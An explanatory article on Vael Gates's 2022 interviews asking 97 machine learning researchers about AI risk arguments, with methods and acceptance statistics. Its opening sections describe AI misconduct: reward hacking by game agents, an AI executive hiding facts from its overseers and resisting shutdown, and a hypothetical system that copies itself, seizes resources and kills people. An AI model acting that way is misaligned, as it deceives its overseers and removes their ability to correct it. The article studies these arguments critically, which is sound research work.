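# Which AI risk arguments persuade machine learning researchers: the 2022 interviews and similar studies

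## The arguments put to researchers, and why their reactions mattered

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that future machine learning systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, even though nobody wants one. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers and presented them with two arguments for AI risk. Months later, Gates asked them whether the conversation had changed anything.

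Both arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which researchers define in many ways. In the interviews, Gates used the term loosely to mean AI that could replace all current human jobs, and gave the example of an AI chief executive.

### An order to maximise profit

Suppose the owners of a company tell their AI chief executive to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. A human manager would have a fair idea of what they meant. A machine learning system's developers instead write down a quantity, such as a reward to increase or a loss to reduce, and training adjusts the system until it scores well on that quantity. Profit is easy to express this way, but exploitation and the open-ended list of things that count as side effects are hard to specify.

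In 2022 researchers found it hard to translate human values, preferences and intentions into mathematics that a system could optimise, and this may still be hard when systems are far more capable. If so, the quantity a system optimises will leave out something its owners care about. A strong optimiser searches widely for ways to score well, including ways its designers never considered, and some of the best-scoring ones will sacrifice whatever was left out. The AI executive might, for example, devise a kind of labour contract that nobody had thought to list as exploitative. Gates presented this argument, called the alignment problem or misspecified-objectives argument, by asking interviewees what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

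Small versions of the failure already existed. Gates (2022), in a talk at Stanford that June, gave the example of Coast Runners, a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the boat to win races but rewarded it for points. Instead of racing, the boat circled in a corner of the course, collecting point-giving items each time they reappeared. Thorstad (2026) gives more examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of AI risk arguments. In one, an agent rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

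People can dispute how much the boat example shows about an AI chief executive. The first half of the claim is easy to grant because it says "exactly". As Thorstad points out, a system that valued green-tea drinking slightly too much would already count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to place far too little value on people keeping control of their future, or value something else so highly that it would accept their losing it.

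Thorstad doubts that misspecified rewards lead that far once systems understand language. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, it refused, answering that the goal was to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. This is decent evidence that the model can tell what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a system would do when its behaviour is shaped by a reward in training rather than a question in a chat window. Interviewees in early 2022 could not have run this test, since GPT-4o came out two years later.

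A system can also go wrong when the reward is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys for their own sake. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The sentence that Gates asked interviewees to judge covers this problem, because the agent did not do what its designers intended, but the explanation before it was only about the difficulty of writing values down.

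### An incomplete memo

The boat's designers could see the problem and change the reward. An obvious reply to the first argument is that engineers will keep testing for such faults and fixing them. The second argument is a reason why this approach might stop working.

Suppose some of the same AI executive's plans are failing because people shut it down. Its objective requires human approval, and the people who give that approval want a one-page memo. A memo that leaves out the awkward information wins approval more reliably than a full one, so a system that pursues its objective well has a reason to write the incomplete memo. Having a goal creates this incentive even without a built-in survival instinct, because a system cannot reach its goal once it is switched off.

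In the talk, Gates quoted Russell's version, in which a robot is told to fetch coffee and "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point as instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue self-preservation, resources and self-improvement because they help with almost any final goal. Gates put a narrower claim to interviewees, the instrumental incentives argument. It says that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure that nobody shuts them off or limits them in pursuing their goals, and that this is dangerous.

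If both arguments hold, developers could not rely on trial and error to get a system's objective right. A system with a slightly wrong objective would resist correction, so they might get only one attempt. Gates then described how this could lead to human extinction. A general system could copy itself, earn money online, buy computing power and improve its own code, and if people stood in its way, it could find means to kill them, such as an engineered pandemic. It would not need to hate anyone; Gates compared people in its path to the ants that humans step on. Gates presented all this as a possibility, not a forecast, and conceded that no system at the time behaved this way, probably because none reasoned well enough or operated in complex enough settings.

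Thorstad objects that agents will not necessarily pursue power just because it is useful to them. He separates the claim that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will seek it. A much stronger claim is that they will seek it to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI executive with several aims might find it useful to stay switched on and still write an honest memo.

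A defender can reply that the first argument puts those scruples in doubt. If developers cannot write down "do not exploit people", the AI executive may lack what keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank. So the second argument depends on a strong form of the first, in which developers leave out a lot. Thorstad himself argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic claim, not that the claim is false.

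This affects how to read the interviews, because each of the two statements combines a prediction with a judgment that something is dangerous, and a person can accept one without the other. When Gates put the second statement to the audience at the talk, one listener typed that they agreed about the incentive but were unsure about the danger. An interviewee with that view could not give a simple answer.

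### Misuse and the failures of present systems

When Gates asked researchers what worried them about AI, they also mentioned bias, loss of privacy, surveillance, manipulation, military uses, systems that fail under attack, and misuse by companies and states. Neither argument is needed to explain misuse, where people use AI for bad ends. If the owners order their AI executive to defraud pensioners and it does, the system has done what they intended.

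Near-term safety research deals with problems in present systems, such as bias, fragility and leaks of private data. It includes work on robustness, privacy, fairness and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). A hiring program that marks women down may have the same root problem as the circling boat, a measure that poorly represented what people wanted. But the program does not resist correction, and nobody expects it to cause human extinction. Alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The two fields overlap, and Gates thought that work on robustness might carry over to advanced systems better than work on fairness would.

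One researcher can hold several of these worries at once. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) records a conversation on 2 February 2022 with a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Duvenaud feared runaway growth in the power of machines. He feared just as much that ordinary governments would slide into permanent dystopia, with AI making control easier, and he wondered why AI safety people did not talk about that more. He also complained that, as AI safety entered the mainstream, people were deliberately conflating it with building a robot nanny that will not hurt a child. A researcher who reports being "worried about AI", or working on "safety", may therefore mean something that neither of the two arguments addresses.

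### The field in early 2022

At the time of the interviews, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could already generate text, translate, and produce some code and mathematics. Gates pointed to it in the interviews as a sign that systems were becoming more general. PaLM, a larger language model from Google, and Gato, a DeepMind system that used a single network to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, came out after the interviews, in April and May 2022. By Gates's account, the predicted date for a weak form of general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved earlier, to 2030, when those papers appeared. ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

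Few people worked on the problem. In January 2023, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimated that around 400 people worldwide (90% range: 200 to 1,000) worked directly on reducing the chances of an AI-related existential catastrophe, about three quarters of them on technical research. Some worked on safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, at the company Anthropic, or at a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Duvenaud spoke of a "weird little community", and thought that some researchers stayed out of it simply because it was obscure.

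### Why anyone asked, and what they hoped for

Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), the notice for the June talk, gives a public reason for the interviews: AI may do great good and great harm, and society does not understand how AI developers see the benefits and risks of their own work. The interviews were also useful to people who already believed the arguments, because machine learning researchers know the systems and their objections test the reasoning. In the talk, Gates cited a 2016 survey of conference authors that found a median probability of 5% for an outcome as bad as human extinction. But a probability does not show which steps of an argument a person accepts and which they reject.

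Researchers' reactions also mattered for recruitment. Gates worried that the alignment community was growing more slowly than the effort to make AI more capable, and ended the talk hoping that more researchers would join. In July 2022 Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which funded outreach projects of this sort. Gates later founded the nonprofit Arkose, according to the profile *Vael Gates* on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. When it closed for lack of funding, Arkose (2025) reported that its staff had held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 to speed up their involvement in safety research.

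Opinions within the community differed. Duvenaud was afraid of the field growing much faster than it already was, because he had seen how hard it is to get rid of people who care about status and pointless questions. Not every project set out to persuade, either. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller (2023) introduced an interactive guide, drawn mostly from Gates's interviews, where readers say whether they agree with each argument and then see answers to the objections they select. Its goal was "not necessarily to convince" but to help readers understand their own position. Trötzmüller and Gates wondered whether so much text against a reader's objections might create resistance.

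Still, the people asking the questions often hoped for a particular answer, and participants may have noticed. People tend to give the answer they think the questioner wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is more likely to distort a polite "good point" at the end of a call than a report of having changed jobs.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Persuaded" can mean several things. A researcher may like a presentation, finding it clear, well pitched and worth passing on, but still doubt its content. Trötzmüller, for example, liked the look and feel of his own guide but had reservations about the rigour of its arguments. A researcher may also accept an argument's reasoning without changing their beliefs, because they may have agreed with it for years. Beliefs can also change without acceptance, as when someone rejects both arguments but leaves the conversation expecting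 AGI sooner than before.

Researchers who are convinced of the risk may still not change what they work on, which is hard for anyone with an established career. Duvenaud was already convinced of the danger before Gates interviewed him. He shared many of the AI safety community's fears and told Gates that he had spent hundreds of hours on safety research. Yet he was working in another area, partly because it was "a really fun niche", and he had given up halfway on some safety papers that he later wished he had finished.

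The timing of a question also matters. Arkose reported that 78% of professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but that figure covers only the 52% who gave feedback immediately afterwards. They had not had time to do anything differently, so the figure measures enthusiasm and perhaps intention.

Evidence on the four outcomes comes from the 97 interviews and their follow-up, Gates's study of readings (posted December 2022), reports of informal conversations, surveys and a randomised reading test. Later interviews add the views of researchers at frontier laboratories and of safety specialists, including the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

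## How the 97 interviews were carried out

The 97 interviews come from two projects. Gates conducted 86 of them between 2 February and 4 March 2022 as an academic study under an ethics board. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, released 11 more that were separate from the university study. Five of the 11 interviewees were experts, mostly senior, whose opinions about safety seemed especially useful. The other six, like the 86, had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Gates's descriptions differ on whether these 92 people's papers were accepted.

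Nearly all the study's totals combine the two groups. The five experts had thought about alignment far more than the other 92 people, but five people out of 97 can shift a percentage by at most about five points.

### Who answered the email

Gates recruited people by cold email and paid them for their time, offering more for the 11 separate interviews. In a comment under the transcripts, Gates summarized the email, which described a Stanford postdoc's study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field. It included two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about how the recipient would change colleagues' views. Gates left AI safety and the risks of advanced AI out of the email to avoid biasing the sample.

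*Interviews*, the project's web page, describes the 92 conference authors as randomly selected. Only the people Gates emailed can have been chosen at random, because few of them replied. Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%, which would mean more than 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. Gates thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money.

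The email probably didn't attract many people who already cared about existential risk, since it gave them no particular reason to reply. Only two or three interviewees already worked on the safety of advanced systems. It is harder to rule out that the sample favors sociable people, who may be quicker to grant an interviewer's point, or at least to say they do. That would make agreement look somewhat more common than it is in the field.

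Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men (90%), eight were women and two were of another gender. Their median age was about 30, assuming they finished their first degree at 22. PhD students were the largest group, with 38, and only three interviewees were full professors. Sixty-six people (68%) worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Most worked in the United States (57), followed by Canada (nine) and the United Kingdom (seven). However, only 27 had earned their first degree in the United States, while 11 had earned theirs in China and 11 in India.

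The median h-index was 8, meaning that a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each. The interviewees were active but mostly junior researchers. The interviews are much weaker evidence of what the people building the largest models thought, although a few interviewees worked at OpenAI or DeepMind.

The timing of the interviews may also have affected the answers. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through them, and researchers brought it up. Gates (2022) said in the Stanford talk that the war may have made the world feel less stable and existential risk more real. The war also gave people something vivid to worry about other than AI, so it could have shifted the results in either direction.

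### The order of the questions

Each interview took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, so Gates had a list of questions but could reorder or drop them and ask follow-ups. Gates first asked about the person's research area, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and then what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Many interviewees had never thought that far ahead and found the last question hard to answer.

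Before asking about AGI, Gates gave a short speech that started with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and went on to what GPT-3 could do ten years later. Gates said that if money, talent, and better algorithms and hardware kept arriving, such systems might become very general, or they might hit a limit and need a new approach. Gates then asked whether the interviewee thought AGI would ever happen, by any route, and if so, when. Most of the speech gave reasons to expect progress, so interviewees heard a case for AGI just before they said whether they expected it.

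Gates then presented the alignment problem and instrumental incentives arguments, each with its story about the AI chief executive. Gates also asked whether people had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. The last questions were whether they would work on alignment research and whether the conversation had changed their minds. When there was time, Gates also asked about policy, the public and colleagues.

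| Question | Interviewees with a recorded answer, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Biggest benefits of AI | 89 |
| Biggest risks of AI | 95 |
| The world in at least 50 years | 95 |
| Whether and when AGI will happen | 96 |
| Alignment problem argument | 95 |
| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 |
| Whether they would work on alignment research | 55 |
| Whether they changed their mind in the interview | 58 |
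| What they would change about colleagues' views | 41 |
| Policy | 28 |
| The public and the media | 10 |

The script changed as the study went on. Gates interviewed Duvenaud on the first day and began by asking what motivated him in his work, but dropped that question from later interviews. They then discussed his hopes and worries, followed by what colleagues, policymakers and the media should think. About 21 minutes in, Gates brought up AGI timelines as a "sort of unrelated question". In the published transcript, time runs out before Gates presents either argument to him.

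### An interview on the finished script

The anonymous *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), one of the 11 separate interviews, closely follows the later script. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, hoped that AI would help people understand the brain and feared its use in surveillance and military targeting. They expected technology to be better in 50 years but society to be much the same.

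In one 39-minute call with a neuroscientist, the question about AGI took up 18 minutes. The neuroscientist thought current methods were very unlikely to produce AGI and would say only that it was at least 50 years away. Gates asked about the view that scaling up existing systems would be enough, and later added that DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved things Gates would not have expected. The neuroscientist called those results extremely impressive but remained sceptical.

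The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the alignment problem argument, partly because they doubted that a society or a company could ever agree on what an AI's objective should be. They went on to talk about institutions that abuse people. Gates had been making a different point, that values are hard to turn into mathematics, and returned to it by suggesting that aligning an AI with even one person might be difficult. The neuroscientist agreed with that too.

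Their answer to the instrumental incentives argument was less clear. They said it depended heavily on the objective, and that it seemed ridiculous to have an AI chief executive maximise profit instead of people's happiness. They then said that simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems, and that they would certainly not build such a thing. A reader could take this as accepting the argument or as objecting that nobody sensible would choose that objective.

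The neuroscientist had heard of AI safety but not of AI alignment. Gates explained the term, made the case for existential risk and asked what would lead them to work on preventing it. The neuroscientist said they would have to be convinced that the field was heading that way within the next few years, and that they had their own interests and priorities. They said they had not particularly changed their mind, though they had enjoyed the conversation. Gates asked, half joking, whether people who said that were lying.

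At the end of the interview, the neuroscientist asked what it was for, and Gates mentioned being part of the AI alignment community. An attentive interviewee could have guessed this earlier, because Gates had already described the community and said it had money.

### An interviewer who argued back

Gates wanted a dialogue and often debated the answers. Some researchers believed that human intelligence was too special for a machine to match. Gates replied that evolution had produced it, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. When researchers wanted to discuss consciousness, Gates tried to move the conversation on, because an AI could be dangerous without it.

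Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer who argues back can clear up misunderstandings, as with the neuroscientist's first reason for agreeing, and can see whether an objection holds up after a reply. But arguing back also made the interviews partly an attempt to persuade. Nine people said at different points both that AGI would happen and that it would not. The project team checked four of them and found that they estimated when AGI would happen after saying that it would not, which suggests that they revised their view while talking to Gates.

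The interviewer's manner probably mattered as well. In the notes published with the 11 transcripts, Gates compared the interviews to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors". Gates thought the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affected how open the interviewee was, separately from how persuasive the arguments were. Gates wrote that being noticeably friendly, knowing the field and having a Stanford post probably helped. According to Stanford HAI, Gates had built models of how people collaborate for a doctorate in computational cognitive science. A less friendly interviewer, or one with less standing, might have got less agreement with the same script.

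### From conversations to counts

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read the transcripts and added most of the tags, which were labels used to count similar answers. Gates added others and sometimes corrected Huang's. They created the tags to capture common themes without following a formal scheme, and some tags cover quite different answers.

The tagging was not blind. When deciding whether someone had accepted an argument, a tagger could know what else that person had said and what the project was about. Gates did not check every tag. Because one person did most of the tagging, there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have agreed, and readers could easily disagree about answers like the neuroscientist's second one. Tagging errors may not all bias the results in the same direction, but they make small differences between groups hard to trust.

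Maheen Shermohammed carried out the statistical analysis. To compare groups, she needed one verdict per person, so she counted anyone tagged "valid" as accepting the argument, even if they had also been tagged "invalid". A researcher who objects, hears Gates's reply and then grants that the argument makes sense counts as accepting it, and so does one who agrees at first and then thinks of an objection. Because Gates argued for one side, this rule will tend to raise the acceptance figures.

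The labels for research fields are also rough. The team labeled researchers once from what they said in the interview and again from their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two sets of labels did not match closely. The team trusted the second set more, partly because the person assigning labels had more experience by then. One researcher could belong to several fields, and some fields had fewer than ten people.

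Mary Collier Wilks gave guidance on the interviews, and Tobi Gerstenberg was Gates's faculty mentor. Gates's AI Safety Field Building Hub supported the analysis. The team was open about the weaknesses of its tagging and invited others to redo it, but the people who collected and counted the answers had a stake in the growth of alignment research.

### The questions Gates skipped

Almost everyone has a recorded answer on AGI and on the two arguments, so missing answers can't distort those results much. Six people have no answer on instrumental incentives, and some of them may have run out of time before reaching that question.

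To avoid frustrating researchers who thought AGI would never happen or had rejected the arguments, Gates tended not to ask them about working on alignment research. Among those who rejected the instrumental incentives argument, 78% have no recorded answer to this question, compared with 25% of those who accepted it. The people most likely to say no are therefore underrepresented, so interest in alignment research is probably lower in the whole group than among those who answered.

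Skipping the question also distorts comparisons between sceptics and others. Gates presumably asked the sceptics who seemed most open to the question, which would make sceptics look closer to the people who accepted the arguments than they were.

Gates also avoided asking people whether they had changed their mind when that seemed very unlikely, especially if they seemed frustrated. Gates (2022) acknowledged in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that this inflated the result. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 (41%) said yes. If the other 39 had all said no, the share would be 24 of 97, or 25%. The true figure is probably in between, because Gates asked the question explicitly only in later interviews, so some early interviewees have no answer for reasons unrelated to their views.

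### The public transcripts

Gates at first planned to keep the 86 study transcripts private. On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed those 86 people to ask about lasting effects and to request permission to publish anonymised versions. Seventy-two agreed, ten refused and four never replied. The other 11 interviewees had agreed to publication before their interviews, bringing the number of public transcripts to 83. Duvenaud and another researcher, Michael Littman, also let Gates publish theirs under their own names.

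The study's counts cover all 97 people, including the 14 whose transcripts stayed private. Anyone redoing the tagging has only the other 83 transcripts, in which the editors cut some passages or replaced them with short summaries.

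## How many interviewees accepted each argument, and who they were

More than half of the interviewees accepted each argument at some point in the conversation. Of the 95 people with a recorded answer on the alignment problem argument, 55 (58%) called it valid. Of the 91 with a recorded answer on the instrumental incentives argument, 55 (60%) called it valid. But more than half also rejected each argument at some point. Fifty-eight people called the alignment problem argument invalid, and 51 said the same of the instrumental incentives argument.

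The figures are compatible because one person could receive both tags during a long discussion. Someone could therefore truthfully report from the same data either that most of these researchers accepted the arguments or that most rejected them.

### People who said both

At some point in their interviews, 55 of the 95 people called the alignment problem argument valid and 58 called it invalid. At least 18 people must have said both, because only 40 never called it valid, and even if all 40 called it invalid, the other 18 of the 58 must be among the 55. So at most 37 of the 95 (39%) accepted the argument throughout. The real number is probably lower, because some of the 40 may only have been unsure, and for each of the 40 who never called it invalid, one more of the 55 must have said both.

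Of the 91 people, 55 called the instrumental incentives argument valid at some point, and 51 called it invalid at some point. At least 15 therefore said both, and at most 40 (44%) accepted it throughout.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
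| Never called it valid | 40 (42%) | 36 (40%) |
| Said both, at least | 18 (19%) | 15 (16%) |
| Accepted it throughout, at most | 37 (39%) | 40 (44%) |

The 58% is best read as the share of interviewees who accepted the alignment problem argument at least briefly, and the 39% as the largest possible share who never rejected it. Even a random sample of 95 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and these were volunteers from the small fraction of researchers who answered Gates's email.

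### Whether one argument persuaded more people

Fifty-five people accepted each argument, and the shares differ (58% and 60%) only because four fewer people have a recorded answer on instrumental incentives. Including the six people with no answer on that argument would put its share between 57%, if all six had rejected it, and 63%, if all six had accepted it. The ceilings of 39% and 44% are further apart, but the true figures below them could be in the opposite order. The counts are not good evidence that either argument persuaded more people than the other.

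In the June 2022 talk, Gates said that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about the alignment problem, partly because the argument implied that things might be very dangerous. The final counts do not support that impression. At the time of the talk, the analysis was unfinished and covered only the 86 study interviews. Gates also spent a lot of time debating instrumental incentives, and may have remembered those long disagreements more easily than quick agreements. Interviewees may also have objected more strongly to that argument without rejecting it more often, since the tags do not record the strength of an objection.

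Gates generally presented the alignment problem argument first, so the interviews don't show how many interviewees would have accepted the instrumental incentives argument on its own, or either argument if the order had been reversed.

### How many accepted both arguments

Gates treated accepting both arguments as a more reliable sign of sympathy with the case for AI risk than accepting either one. Of the 90 people who answered both questions, between 32 and 38 (36% to 42%) accepted both arguments at some point.

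That range comes from combining several of the study's counts. The breakdown below covers the 82 people who replied to Gates's follow-up email and counts the few missing answers as not accepting.

| | Accepted instrumental incentives | Did not accept instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment problem | 30 | 17 |
| Did not accept the alignment problem | 16 | 19 |

Of the other 15 interviewees, eight accepted the alignment problem argument and nine accepted the instrumental incentives argument, so between two and eight must have accepted both.

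Of the 82 people in the group, 63 (77%) accepted at least one argument. Of these, 33 accepted only one and 30 accepted both. About 26 people would have accepted both if the two answers were independent, so accepting one argument only weakly predicted accepting the other.

This is surprising, because the danger in the instrumental incentives argument comes from a system protecting a wrong objective. Sixteen people accepted that argument without ever accepting that designers would fail to specify the objective properly. Some of them may have agreed only that the incentive exists. Errors in the tagging would also make the two answers look less related than they were. Either way, the combined measure reflects a single underlying attitude less reliably than Gates hoped.

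### The dates they gave for AGI

Seventy-three of the 97 interviewees (75%) said at some point that AGI would happen, though nine of them also said that it would not. Another 21 people (22%) said only that it would not, most often because they did not see current progress leading to it. Gates was surprised at how many researchers thought AGI would never happen.

The 73 people who expected AGI disagreed widely about the date.

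| When AGI will happen | People who gave this answer, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 (32%) |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 (40%) |
| In more than 200 years | 13 (18%) |
| A very wide range | 20 (28%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several people gave more than one answer. Only 23 of the 97 interviewees (24%) gave an answer that put AGI within 50 years, although some who gave a very wide range may have considered it possible.

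Duvenaud gave one of the shorter estimates. He told Gates that in five or ten years there might be expensive systems that could do intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with humans. Five or ten years after that, he expected so much computing power to be running such systems that everything would change very quickly. He called this the most likely course of events, but said it would probably take ten or twenty years longer.

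Other answers were hard to categorize. When Gates asked the computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) whether "50 plus years" meant a hundred years or a thousand, the researcher did not know. A tagger could reasonably have chosen any of the last three rows of the table. The researcher completely agreed with the alignment problem argument despite expecting AGI to be far off.

### Expecting AGI and accepting the arguments

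People who accepted either argument usually expected AGI, but many who expected AGI accepted neither argument. Shermohammed measured the link between expecting AGI and accepting each argument with Spearman's rho, a rank-order correlation that runs from –1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Rho was 0.28 for the alignment problem and 0.27 for instrumental incentives. The probabilities of finding links at least this strong if the answers were unrelated were 0.006 and 0.012, respectively.

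Gates concluded that expecting AGI is roughly a prerequisite for being concerned about AI risk. But the totals alone explain part of the imbalance. More people expected AGI (73) than accepted the alignment problem argument (55), so at least 18 people must have expected AGI without accepting the argument. And since 73 of the 94 people with a clear view expected AGI, most of those who accepted an argument would have expected AGI even if the two beliefs were unrelated. The correlations are evidence of a moderate link beyond these effects.

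A researcher can logically accept either argument without expecting AGI, since both are about how highly intelligent systems would behave if they existed. Few interviewees seem to have separated whether the reasoning is sound from whether anyone will build such a system. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may find it hard to take the hypothetical AI chief executive seriously, or may hear "this is dangerous" as a claim about the real future.

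Acceptance of the arguments did not vary consistently with how soon people expected AGI. Those who expected it within 50 years or after more than 200 accepted the alignment problem argument more often than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years, but this middle group accepted the instrumental incentives argument most often. People who gave a very wide range were less likely to accept both arguments than those who gave a definite date, but only 18 of them had an answer on both, of whom six accepted both.

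### Differences between research fields

Researchers in computer vision and language processing were more doubtful than most, while those in near-term safety and inference (methods for drawing conclusions from uncertain data) were less doubtful. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train systems through rewards, mostly accepted the alignment problem argument but accepted the instrumental incentives argument at close to the average rate. The table shows the share of people in each field who accepted each argument at some point. The team took the field labels from websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person can appear in several rows.

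| Field | People who answered on instrumental incentives | Accepted the alignment problem | Accepted instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 | 88% | 78% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 82% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 65% | 68% |
| Robotics | 8 | 62% | 50% |
| Optimisation | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 58% | 58% |
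| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 50% | 56% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 44% | 56% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 43% | 53% |
| Language processing | 11 | 42% | 55% |
| Computing | 6 | 33% | 67% |

Many of these groups are very small. In a group of nine, one person changing their answer moves the share accepting an argument by 11 percentage points. Computing researchers appear to be the most sceptical field on one argument and among the least sceptical on the other, but only six were interviewed.

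The table compares 12 fields on two arguments, making 24 comparisons. Researchers usually treat a result as worth attention when p is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. In 24 comparisons, chance would produce about one such result on average. The only one in the table is that near-term safety researchers were more likely to accept the alignment problem argument (rho = 0.23, p = 0.02).

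The result for the near-term safety group is at least plausible, because people who study robustness or interpretability work on systems that do not do what their designers wanted. But the near-term safety label also covered work on advanced systems. Three interviewees already worked on alignment research, and all three accepted both arguments. If all three are in this group, the shares among the other 14 would be 79% for the alignment problem and 64% for instrumental incentives.

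The results for deep learning depended on how the team assigned people to fields. Of the 11 people who described their field as deep learning in the interview and answered on the alignment problem argument, five (45%) accepted it. In the larger group that the team identified from profiles, 65% did. Computer vision and language processing researchers were doubtful about the argument under both methods, which makes that pattern somewhat more believable. Gates planned to use the field results to decide whom to contact next, but warned that they were chaotic and "should not be trusted".

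Computer vision researchers' doubts about AGI may explain some of their doubts about the arguments. They were less likely than others to expect AGI at all (rho = –0.33, p = 0.001). People in language processing were close to the technology behind GPT-3, yet none gave a definite date for AGI within 50 years.

### University rank, citations and workplace

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (rho = –0.37, n = 67, p = 0.002). The correlation is negative because the best university has the lowest number. The ranking was *U.S. News & World Report*'s for whole universities, not computer science departments. University rank was the background factor most strongly linked to accepting the arguments. This might be because researchers at prominent universities are more likely to meet people who worry about AI risk, but the interviews can't be used to test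 that.

The link with university rank could also be due to chance. Shermohammed calculated more than 350 correlations between interviewees' backgrounds and their answers, once using the fields people gave in the interview and once using the fields from their profiles. Each time, about 18 correlations should have p below 0.05 even if no real relationship exists. There were 17 in the first set and 26 in the second. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require p to be below about 0.00014, and the p-value for university rank is well above that. University rank was also linked to each argument separately and to expecting AGI, but the results for the separate arguments are not independent confirmation, because the combined measure is built from them.

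Researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index than those who rejected at least one. Gates described this as more sympathy "among top researchers". But a few very widely cited people can raise an average a lot. Shermohammed compared rank orders instead and found no correlation between h-index and acceptance with p below 0.05. The five mostly senior experts in the sample would also have raised the accepting group's average if they accepted the arguments.

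Acceptance differed little between academia and industry. Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments, a slightly higher share than in industry, though a 2022 survey that Gates also examined found more worry in industry. Age also made little difference, although people who rejected at least one argument may have been a couple of years younger on average.

### What they had heard before

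Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates said that people who knew the word "alignment" could not necessarily define it, and that very few knew the details of either argument. Some had seen the term on Twitter or had a colleague who worked on alignment. Interviewees from OpenAI and DeepMind had heard of it, but people in start-ups or applied work often had not, which did not surprise Gates.

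Reinforcement learning and inference researchers were more likely than others to have heard of alignment, as were senior researchers and those working in the United Kingdom. The link with inference (rho = 0.38, p = 0.0001) is one of the few in the study that pass the strict correction, though it still depends on a handful of people. It also makes it harder to tell whether inference researchers' high acceptance is related to their field or to their earlier exposure to the subject.

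People who had heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. About 62% of those who had heard of alignment accepted the alignment problem argument, compared with about 54% of those who had not. Gates called the general pattern weak but fairly robust. Earlier exposure may have made people more receptive, or people already inclined to worry may have paid more attention to the subject.

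More than half of the interviewees who accepted the alignment problem argument (30 of 55) had never heard of AI alignment before Gates asked about it.

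## Why interviewees rejected the arguments

More than half of the interviewees rejected each argument at some point. Many of their reasons were predictions that engineers would write better objectives, test their systems and monitor them. Other interviewees thought that AGI would never exist, or that humanity faced worse problems.

Trötzmüller built his interactive guide around these objections and took most of its counterarguments from Gates's interviews too. Gates had covered many of the same exchanges in the June 2022 talk. Some of the fullest statements of the objections come from *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), for which Trötzmüller separately interviewed 22 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. All 22 either doubted that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought that the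 movement overrated AI safety.

### Leaving it to normal development

A common reason interviewees gave for rejecting the alignment problem argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. There is a good case for this, since a company cannot make money from an AI chief executive that misunderstands its instructions and so has to fix the misunderstandings. If progress is gradual, failures will also show up first in weak systems, where engineers can learn from them and they do little damage, as when the racing boat went round in circles without hurting anyone.

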